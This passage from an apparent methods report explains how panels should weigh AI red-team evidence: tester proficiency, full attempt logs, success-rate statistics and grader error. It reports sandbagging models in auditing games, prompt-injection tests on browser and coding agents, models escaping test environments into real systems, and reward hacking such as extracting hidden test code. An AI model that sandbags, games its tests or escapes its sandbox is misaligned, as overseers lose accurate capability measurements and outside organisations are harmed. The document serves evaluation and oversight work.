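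The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists red team composition among the factors that can significantly change an exercise's findings. An adjudicator should therefore ask for each tester's results separately. If one of four attackers succeeds every time and the other three never do, the average success rate is 25%, which does not match any attacker's results.

### When experts disagree about the result

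Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of a sample of 1,000 attacks. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the reviewers and the original attacker, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Leaving out the attacker raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55, which is a small reason to have people who didn't run an attack judge it. The researchers also doubted whether their crowdworkers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge some answers.

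Qualified judges may still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. Their agreement on the eight qualities they rated ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm.

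Some psychiatrists consistently rated more harshly than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews showed that this came from different clinical philosophies. One psychiatrist put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the patient engaged. The average of such ratings may match nobody's opinion, and adding more psychiatrists wouldn't remove the difference.

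Agreement can be much higher. The 17 raters in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reached about 0.80 on a similar measure when they rated how harmful AI responses were. Refusals had their own rating level, which may explain part of the gap, since people can easily agree that a model refused. Agreement also depends on the question. Whether a model took over a network is less open to interpretation than whether it gave good advice to a suicidal person. Many biology findings fall in between, because experts must estimate how much a piece of advice would help. For those findings, an adjudicator needs each expert's separate rating and reasons, and should be wary of a report that gives only a consensus.

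### Credentials and demonstrated performance

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that stated requirements for testers ranged from none to professional licences. Reports that describe testers' skill often list credentials or experience. When Anthropic invited 405 people to test a safeguard, it asked applicants to place themselves in one of three groups: newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, and full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by finding flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the resulting distribution. Most readers get less information than this, but the distribution reflects how testers described themselves, not how well they performed.

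American courts have faced the same problem with expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness may qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must also show that the testimony will help whoever decides the facts, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 made explicit that the party must show each of these is more likely than not. The drafting committee explained that many courts had wrongly left juries to weigh weaknesses in the basis for an expert's opinion.

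Federal Rule of Evidence 702 doesn't bind a treaty panel or a regulator, but it shows how much a witness's credentials should count. Suppose one of the four attackers, who has twenty years' experience, states that the model could take over a typical company. Her experience qualifies her to testify, but a judge would still ask what she saw the model do and why results from one replica network would apply to typical companies. The judge wouldn't have to ask how often she had been wrong before, because federal judges may consider a method's known error rate but the rule doesn't require one.

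*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), asked for error rates for methods such as fingerprint comparison, in which an examiner decides whether two samples match. PCAST said that when a method depends on human judgement, researchers have to give many examiners samples with known answers and count the mistakes. It didn't accept experience or professional certification as a substitute. For fingerprints, it concluded that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. It also wanted examiners to take regular proficiency tests, ideally without knowing which samples were tests.

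The US Justice Department declined to adopt the recommendations, and in 2021 disputed that validation must follow a single prescribed study design. The comparison with red teaming is also limited, because others can verify a network takeover from a complete log but can check a fingerprint match only by making another comparison. Error rates therefore matter most for a red team's failures and for successes that only experts can grade, such as laboratory advice.

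### A proficiency test with known answers

Researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran something close to such a test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models for another team to examine. Two of the models were "sandbagging", meaning that they concealed an ability by performing badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that the ability was there. The other three models were decoys with normal abilities and odd habits, such as switching languages.

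The examiners didn't know which of the five models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, they had caught one of the two that were and wrongly flagged all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the second sandbagging model, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that detection rates from one team and so few models aren't reliable.

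A larger version could measure the four attackers. An organiser with no stake in the outcome prepares 40 models, of which 20 can take over a small practice network if a tester draws the ability out. The other 20 can't, and some of those have misleading habits. The attackers spend a day on each model in random order, without knowing how many have the ability, and report whether each one does. The *hit rate* is the share of models with the ability that the attackers report as having it. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of models without the ability that they report as having it. These correspond to the two numbers Kaur needs to weigh a testing procedure.

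The table gives invented results for three teams and the effect of each team's later report on a panel that starts at 20%.

| Team | Reports the ability in the 20 models that have it | Reports it in the 20 that lack it | Panel's probability after a reported success | After a reported failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong in all three skills | 16 | 1 | 80% | 5% |
| Weak at eliciting | 4 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
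| Supplies missing steps or accepts weak results | 18 | 12 | 27% | 6% |

The last team has the highest hit rate, but its successes are the least convincing. An expert who unknowingly does the decisive step will also "succeed" with models that lack the ability, so the false-alarm rate reflects some of the expert's own contribution as well as poor judgement.

Forty models are still a small sample. The strong team's 95% interval runs from 56% to 94% for the hit rate and from 0.1% to 25% for the false-alarm rate. If the true rates were 56% and 25%, a reported success would raise the panel's probability to only about 36%. To show with 95% confidence that a team's false-alarm rate is below 5%, an organiser would have to test the team on 59 models without the ability and see no false alarms, which would take almost twelve working weeks at a day per model.

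A team's score also depends on how the organiser planted the ability. Taylor and colleagues think abilities locked behind a password may be easier to draw out than those a model conceals for its own reasons. Detection rates on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, varied widely with how its builders trained the behaviours in. A proficiency score should come with a description of the models used in the test, and a team's score on small models may not hold for the most advanced ones. PCAST's preference for hidden tests applies here too, so a sponsor could occasionally give a team a reference model during an ordinary contract without telling the team it is a test.

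### Testers that are AI systems

AI systems now do part of the testing, and human testers rely on them. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts used its coding agent Codex to build the harness for their safeguard tests of GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts and outside testers, and also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated red-teamer substantially outperformed humans on one set of tests, but cautions that people may find kinds of attack that the automated red-teamer would not consider.

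The number of computing hours measures effort but doesn't show how likely the search was to find a problem. To judge that, an adjudicator needs the automated tester's hit and false-alarm rates, just as for human testers. These rates are easier to obtain for an automated tester, which can work through dozens of prepared models without taking weeks of anyone's time. *AuditBench* includes an AI investigator for this purpose. Some tools that did well on their own didn't help the investigator when it used them, so the test has to cover the whole combination of model, tools and instructions, and has to be repeated when any of them changes.

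Automated testers can also contribute domain knowledge. If the attacking model is more capable than the one under test, its messages may already contain the decisive step.

Often an AI system judges the result as well. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), an attack counts as successful when a second language model classifies the response as unsafe. Such a judge may have no more weapons expertise than a crowdworker. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a paper on AI systems that attack networks to find weaknesses, argues that "model agreement is not evidence" and that every claim needs raw tool output that a check outside the model doesn't reject. To test this, the tester plants a plausible but fabricated transcript and sees whether the resulting claim gets into the report.

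People still affect the results of automated testing because they write the tester's instructions. In the simulations for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm explicitly. A report should also describe the skill of whoever wrote the instructions, since that person is in effect one of the testers.

### When the testers' names must stay secret

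Some testers can't be named, for instance because they work on weapons for a government. OpenAI accepts that a report may leave out details for reasons of security or confidentiality. The adjudicator can usually do without the names, provided the report describes the skills. For the four attackers, an entry might read:

> The testers were four professional network attackers with 6 to 15 years' experience. Two had tested AI models in at least five earlier campaigns, and the other two had never tested one. Two other attackers, who took no part in the testing, graded the logs separately and agreed. In a known-answer test in March 2026, the team reported the ability in 16 of 20 models that had it and in 1 of 20 that lacked it.

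None of this identifies anyone, though in a small field even years of experience might. In that case an independent body could vouch for the entry, as STREAM allows for dangerous details. Giving each tester a permanent code name would also let a panel follow that person's record across reports. A panel can come close to the cross-examination an expert faces in court by sending a member with security clearance to question the testers in private.

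If a sponsor won't disclose even the testers' skills, the panel has to allow for the possibility that they were weak. If it thinks the team is equally likely to resemble the first or the second in the table, a reported failure lowers the panel's probability from 20% to about 12%. The same failure from a team known to be strong would have lowered it to 5%.

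## Obtain the full attempt record, failures included

In the invented example, the four attackers took over the replica network once in nine attempts. They should report both numbers and hand over the *attempt record*, a log of everything they tried, including failures and abandoned approaches. Without it, a panel can't tell whether the model usually succeeds or got lucky. Even a skilled and honest team can give the wrong impression by reporting only the success.

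### One success in how many attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 40 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% | 98% |
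| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 32% |

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova and colleagues, re-examines a published comparison in which researchers tested their own jailbreak method against a rival on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. With their own method, they generated 392 answers to each forbidden request, picked the most promising and counted the request as a success if that answer was harmful. With the rival method, they generated one answer per request. The scores were 0.89 and 0.31, and the researchers concluded that their method was more effective. But a request that works one time in a hundred would succeed about 98% of the time with 392 answers and 1% of the time with one, so the scores can't support that conclusion.

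Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition achieves by itself. They took 160 requests from another study, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods, and sent each one unaltered 50 times to a small version of Llama 2 set to vary its answers widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In the original study, the best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%.

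The comparison between 83% and 88% is rough because the two studies used different judges. Many of the 160 requests also asked for nothing very harmful, so neither figure measures a dangerous ability. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers often can't fix such faults afterwards without finely detailed logs of the experiment. They had to run new experiments themselves because the existing logs weren't enough.

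One apparent success after many failures may not settle whether a model has an ability, because the chance of at least one false success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a false success, for instance because a tester misreads a log, the chance of at least one is about 9% in nine attempts and about 60% in ninety.

The panel in this example starts at a 20% probability that the model has the ability. If the attackers made nine attempts, and a capable model had a 60% chance of producing a reported takeover in that many, the report raises the probability to about 63%. If they made ninety attempts, the report raises it to only about 30%, even if a capable model were certain to succeed at least once. A panel that doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell which figure applies.

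The number of successes matters as well. One takeover in ninety attempts is about what a 1% error rate would produce without any help from the model, but thirty in ninety is far more than that error rate could explain.

### What zero successes rule out

If forty independent attempts all fail, a panel can calculate the highest plausible success rate by finding the rate at which forty failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.05 gives about 7.2%, and dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same result. Kaur applies this rule to 520 prompts with no successes and gets an upper bound of 0.57%.

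Nine failures in nine attempts give an upper bound of 28% on the model's success rate, so the attackers could truthfully write "no successful intrusion in nine attempts" about a model that breaks in more than one time in four.

Some authors use a stricter convention that splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval, which raises the upper bound for forty failures from 7.2% to 8.8%. Either convention is acceptable if the report states which one it uses.

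Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, reports a zero with enough detail for readers to check it. The study tested whether AI agents that operate a web browser would obey malicious instructions planted in web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 obeyed in none of 140 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 2.60% on the stricter convention. Saban excluded another 18 attempts at a banking task because the correct answer changed during the experiment, and disclosed that two of them had counted as successful attacks. Including all 18 gives 2 in 158 and an upper bound of about 4.5%. The exclusion looks justified, but readers who disagree can use the higher figure.

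The bound covers only the kind of attempt the testers made. When Saban planted instructions in files for coding agents, one method succeeded against the same model, Sonnet 4.6, in 40 of 40 attempts. An automated attacker also failed in all 100 attempts on the browser agents, but it had at most five tries at each target and cost about $10 in total. Saban warns that a stronger attacker with more tries might do better.

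### What counts as an attempt

Kaur points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, although the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The share of answers that were harmful is therefore unknown, and that is the figure that matters for a public release, because users receive answers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate.

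A trial is harder to define when the attackers are people. Their attempts are not independent, because testers learn from each failure and share ideas and software with colleagues. Under Kaur's rule that a whole campaign is one trial, a second trial has to start fresh, with a different person or at least a different random starting point, and carry nothing over from the first.

Suppose the forty failed attempts came from four testers who made ten each, and that any two attempts by the same tester have a correlation of 0.3. The usual statistical model for such clusters, the beta-binomial, raises the upper bound from 7% to about 16%. Even that figure is doubtful because testers learn, and a tester's eleventh attempt may be much better than the first ten.

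A more honest way to report human work is by sessions, tester-hours and cost per success. A session is one tester's work from a fresh start until a success or a time limit, which the report has to state. The review behind *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found exercises lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks, so without a stated limit, forty failed sessions could mean 20 hours of work or 80 weeks.

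The invented attackers needed 320 tester-hours and $50,000 for their single takeover. If they had failed throughout, and the chance of success were the same in every hour, their record would still be compatible with one success every 107 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work for one person.

A second takeover should cost less, because the harness now exists. Model use cost $2,000 across nine attempts, or about $222 each. If the attackers kept the harness fixed and reset the network each time, the attempts are close to independent. At the observed rate of one success in nine, each further takeover would cost about $2,000. But that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 48%, so the cost could be as low as $460 or as high as $79,000. The panel should see this range alongside the average.

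### Two reports that give the counts

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is a good example. It reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. Since the three successes took all 32 steps, the seven failures must have averaged about 18, which is more than halfway. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

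AISI also states the token budget and the number of runs behind each model's curve. Its chart marks the budget beyond which several models have fewer runs, and shades the range from the worst run to the best.

The post also reports that the model could not complete the Cooling Tower range, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI also warns that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and it declines to say whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

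Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model would finish the range, because 3 successes in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%.

More attempts are possible when the model works alone. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server, whereas earlier studies had typically reported one to ten runs per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services on the server in 85 of its 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o mini in 56 and the small open model qwen2.5-coder in 25.

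None of these is a leading model today, but the spread matters to anyone reading a report based on a few runs. If two laboratories each ran GPT-4o mini once, they would get opposite results about half the time. Five runs of the qwen model would all fall short about 24% of the time.

### What the log must hold

Erdem corrected one of the report's main findings after reading every log. An earlier draft reported that Claude Sonnet 4 often refused on safety grounds, but the supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The outage cut short 39 runs, the only ones in which Claude failed to break into all three services. An adjudicator who had only the draft's summary would have attributed those failures to the model's safety training.

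Erdem also found that the testing software had left Claude on a setting that makes answers more random than those of the other three models. A log should therefore include the settings as well as the conversations.

| Entry in the log | What it lets a panel check |
| --- | --- |
| The instructions given to testers, including spoken ones | What the team was looking for |
| Every message and tool action, with the time and the tester's code name | How many attempts there were, and who supplied the decisive step |
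| Model version, settings and active safeguards for each attempt | Whether all the attempts were on the same system |
| Harness version, targets and the network access that was actually open | Whether a fault in the setup affected the result |
| How each attempt ended, and who or what decided | Whether the model failed, the tester gave up or the connection broke |
| Hours, tokens and money for each attempt | Cost per success |
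| Everything left out of the analysis, and the reason | Whether the exclusions changed the answer |

Testing software can record much of this attempt history automatically. The testing platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) stores the prompt, the response, the score, the timing and the model's identifier for every attack, and links each finding to the full conversation.

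Reports can also omit the instructions given to the red team. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* covers some exercises that came with full prompts, and other reports that mention red teaming without describing the instructions. The paper calls results without the instructions "uninterpretable". That is too strong when a complete log documents a network takeover, but it is fair when a report says the team found nothing.

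A report should list excluded runs separately. The package that accompanies *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, contains 5,040 completed runs, 3,456 of them in the main retained set, and separately records excluded pilots, connection tests and two failed validations. Erdem released all 400 logs, but the testing software had automatically deleted and retried any run in which every step failed. That was probably harmless, since those were connection failures, but nobody can check now. Moving the failed runs to a separate folder would have taken almost no effort.

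The complete log of a dangerous success is one of the details that only a trusted body should receive.

### Whether the log is complete and unaltered

Testers can easily prove that nobody changed a log after they wrote it. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and there is no practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. The team can send the adjudicator a hash of its log every evening without revealing the contents, and months later the adjudicator can recompute the hashes and compare them. If each day's file also includes the previous day's hash, nobody can drop a day unnoticed.

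Because a hash can't show that the log was complete when the team made it, the adjudicator needs a record that the testers don't control. When a team reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer can count the requests and tokens that the testing account used. If the log accounts for 60 million tokens and the developer's records show 90 million, the team has to explain the other 30 million. Testers who run an open model on their own machines leave no second record, so an outside party would have to run the logging.

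Complete logs also let people investigate questions that nobody thought of during the test. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its stored cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a model had reached the internet and broken into real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the break-ins.

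Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a sample of a few hundred logs would almost certainly have missed them. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and believed it, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open. The log should therefore record the network access that was open during the test as well as the access the testers intended. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, recommends that every evaluation leave a dated record of this kind, and warns that otherwise logs may expire before anyone discovers the fault.

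Anthropic reported in a September follow-up that its first count was incomplete because its search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed the gap while assembling material for METR, the independent evaluator it had asked to investigate, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Since a company that kept its records and was actively looking still missed some transcripts, an adjudicator shouldn't accept a statement that a record is complete without an outside check.

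Anthropic's interpretation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. By September, after a closer reading and rerunning the models from points within the transcripts, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. A written summary from July would have recorded only the first interpretation.

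### Registering the plan and the stopping rule

Kaur proposes that developers register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide on deployment, so that nobody can reframe the exercise after seeing the results. Medical researchers do this for drug trials. A red team invents its prompts as it goes, so it can't register them in advance, but it can register who will test, for how many hours, what will count as a success, which faults justify excluding an attempt and when the work will stop.

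The stopping rule can inflate the reported success rate. Suppose a team runs a model until the first takeover, then reports one success in however many attempts that took. If the true success rate is 10%, the rates reported by many such teams would average about 26%, because a team that is lucky on its first attempt reports 100%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts beforehand and complete them all whatever happens. A team that wants to stop searching once something works can instead register a set number of further runs and estimate the rate from those alone.

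A sponsor can bias the result the other way by ending a test when the model starts to make progress. If the registered plan was for 320 hours and the log ends at 200, the panel has reason to ask why.

Plans sometimes change for good reasons. Saban registered a test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to allow a direct comparison with earlier papers, but Anthropic withdrew the model before the test could run. Because Saban registered the test and reported that it never ran, readers know that the comparison is missing and why. Erdem states that cost and time determined the choice of 100 runs per model, with no calculation of how many were needed, and gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for rates near 50%.

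Publishing a plan could help attackers or let a developer train the model for the test. The team can avoid both problems by filing the plan confidentially with the regulator, or by publishing only its hash until the work is over.

### Results that nobody published

In October 2024, about 40 people spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise connected with NIST, the US standards agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but the finished report was never published. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A participant's blog post,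 *unofficial publication* (2025), confirmed that the report had gone unpublished but gave no official reason.

In a short paper, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the organisers (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) have since written that four model owners submitted systems and that the testers came from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online exercise. That doesn't match the figure of about 40 participants, which may include other people at the event. The paper gives no counts of attempts or successes. An adjudicator who saw the figure 139 would not know how many attempts produced it, how the successes were divided among the four systems or whether any were serious.

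A reader could also easily look up the wrong report. NIST released *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in November 2025, but that report came from NIST's earlier pilot exercise, which tested seven applications from five organisations.

Published reports can mislead when other results are withheld, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a developer commissions five independent teams with the same reporting rates as the testers in the first calculation, 60% for a capable model and 10% for any other, and releases one report from a team that found nothing. If the panel believes this was the only test, the failure lowers its probability that the model is capable from 20% to 10%. But even if the model is capable, at least one of the five teams would fail 92% of the time, so the developer would nearly always have a reassuring report to release.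 A panel that knew about the other four tests but not their results would lower its probability only to about 19%.

The adjudicator should therefore ask the sponsor for a signed list of every red-team campaign it commissioned on the model, including unfinished ones, with dates and the teams' names or code names. Outside testers can confirm their own entries if their contracts allow them to tell a regulator that the work took place.

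## Check that the success was real and came from the model

The four attackers could submit a complete, unaltered log and still be wrong that the model carried out a takeover. The model may have done something that only resembles a takeover, or one of the attackers may have done the hard part. An adjudicator should settle whether the takeover happened before deciding how much of it to credit to the model.

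### A written rule for success

Graders need the definition of success that the team registered before the first attempt. Without it, testers who have spent two weeks with a model will be tempted to broaden the definition to include the best result they saw.

A precise scoring rule can still measure the wrong thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the example of counting a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Graders would always agree on the count, but it would have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues also found a real case in the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Of the ten requests in that category, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, that seven were borderline, and that the policy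 clearly allowed the other two.

For the invented network, the rule might read:

> An attempt succeeds if the model reads an administrator-only file that the organisers placed on the central server, and no tester messaged the model after the attempt began. A written plan, a stolen password or control of an ordinary workstation does not count.

The rule excludes tester messages because the developer's threshold concerns a break-in without human help. A grader can apply this rule to a log in minutes. A biology rule, such as "accurate and specific enough for a trained technician to follow", requires much more judgement, so the report should also describe the borderline cases and how the graders settled them.

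### What a grader's mistakes do to the count

Graders make two kinds of mistake, and each has a rate. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader marks as successes. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that the grader marks as successes. They resemble a team's hit and false-alarm rates, but apply to single outputs instead of whole models. Together they determine the success rate that a report will show on average:

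observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems. Half of all attacks really succeed against each, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but its scores average 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. The error rates in the table follow from these figures.

| System | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Observed rate |
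| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

A reader would conclude that B is much easier to attack, even though only the judge's mistakes differ. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate wouldn't reveal the problem.

When real successes are rare, a larger share of the reported ones are false. If only 1 in 100 attacks on system A succeeded, the same judge would mark nearly 17% as successes (0.76 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99), and about 95 of every 100 reported successes would be false.

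Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This correction works well for the systems in the table but badly when successes are rare. If the judge's false positive rate on system A were 0.16 and the panel believed it was 0.15, the formula would turn a true success rate of 1% into an estimate of 2.6%. For a dangerous ability, it is better to have people check every reported success than to correct the average.

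Some of these differences between systems have known causes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which automated judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that use garbled text may also provoke made-up answers, which common judges tend to count as successes. In the study that generated 392 answers per request, the judge at first counted as successes some responses that contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

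### Grading blind

A human grader who knows that an answer came from a much-discussed new model may read danger into it, and one who works for the developer may overlook danger. *Blind grading* hides the source of each answer from the graders. Someone who took no part in the test removes the names and mixes the model's answers with answers the same experts wrote using only the internet.

The organisers can also add answers whose quality they already know. Suppose a specialist contributes 20 correct procedures and 20 that read just as well but each contain one fatal error. If the graders approve 18 of the correct ones and 4 of the faulty ones, their TPR is 0.9 and their FPR is 0.2. If they approve 30% of the model's answers, the formula gives a true rate of about 14%, less than half the apparent rate.

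Blinding can fail because language models have a recognisable style. Putting every answer into one format helps, but whoever rewrites them may correct mistakes without noticing. A simple check is to ask the graders at the end to guess the source of each answer, since mostly correct guesses would show that the blinding failed.

### Output that reads well and doesn't work

Some errors can't be found by reading a model's output. An expert reader may also fill a gap in a procedure from memory without noticing it. The remedy for both problems is to test the output, in a simulation or physically.

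The replica network does this for the four attackers. In biology, nobody should produce a dangerous pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work, so testers have to use harmless materials that call for similar techniques. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, describe tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how GPT-4o helps people with standard laboratory tasks, such as maintaining and propagating cells. A success with a harmless stand-in shows that the advice works for the shared techniques. It doesn't cover any step that only the dangerous version requires. (Laboratory trials with novices measure uplift, which is a different question.)

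An automatic test can also pass work that a person would reject. METR, an independent evaluator, scores its tasks with programs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, follow-up work found that AI performance drops substantially when the work is scored as a whole.

### When the model cheats

A model can also produce the required result without doing the task. OpenAI calls this *reward hacking* when the model gets credit through a shortcut in the task, the scorer or the surrounding software. The headline figure can depend on whether such attempts count as successes.

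METR measures the 50% time horizon, which works like AISI's measure except that the model has to succeed half the time instead of 80%. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found reward hacking among the successes, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those runs as successes.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a harder case. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

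| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and METR also considers its tasks unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. An adjudicator who received only one of the figures could have been badly misled with no way of knowing it.

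METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. A panel should therefore give this verdict less weight than one based on METR's own measurements.

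METR's procedure for finding cheats is a reasonable model for red-team reports. METR makes six independent runs at each task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. OpenAI says a report should also show which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. The number of disqualified successes will still leave out any cheating that nobody noticed.

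In some cases, the panel has to judge how closely the test matches the real world. Suppose the model took over the replica network with an administrator's password that the organisers had left in a setup file. The attempt should count if real companies often leave passwords in such files, because a real attacker could get in the same way. If the file exists only because someone built the replica in a hurry, the attempt shows little about real companies and the panel should disqualify it.

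A disqualified attempt may still be evidence of a different capability. A model that extracts hidden test code from its environment hasn't shown that it can do the programming task, but it has shown some skill at finding weaknesses in software. That skill is relevant to a panel ruling on a cyber threshold.

### What the same people manage without the model

Once the panel accepts that the takeover happened, it needs to know whether the takeover would have happened without the model. The usual way to find out is to include a *control condition*, such as the internet-only group in an uplift study.

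*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reports the results of an early expert exercise of this kind, run in 2023 by RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Each of the four scenarios had three teams. One had only the internet, and the other two had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models. The organisers assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

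Four biology experts and four security experts graded the plans. They scored biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score, called viability, was the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with 3 and 3 gets 3.0. Lowering the score for one weak part makes sense here because an attack needs both parts to work.

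| Cells | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only (4 cells) | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A (4) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B (4) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model (8) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which starts at 7.

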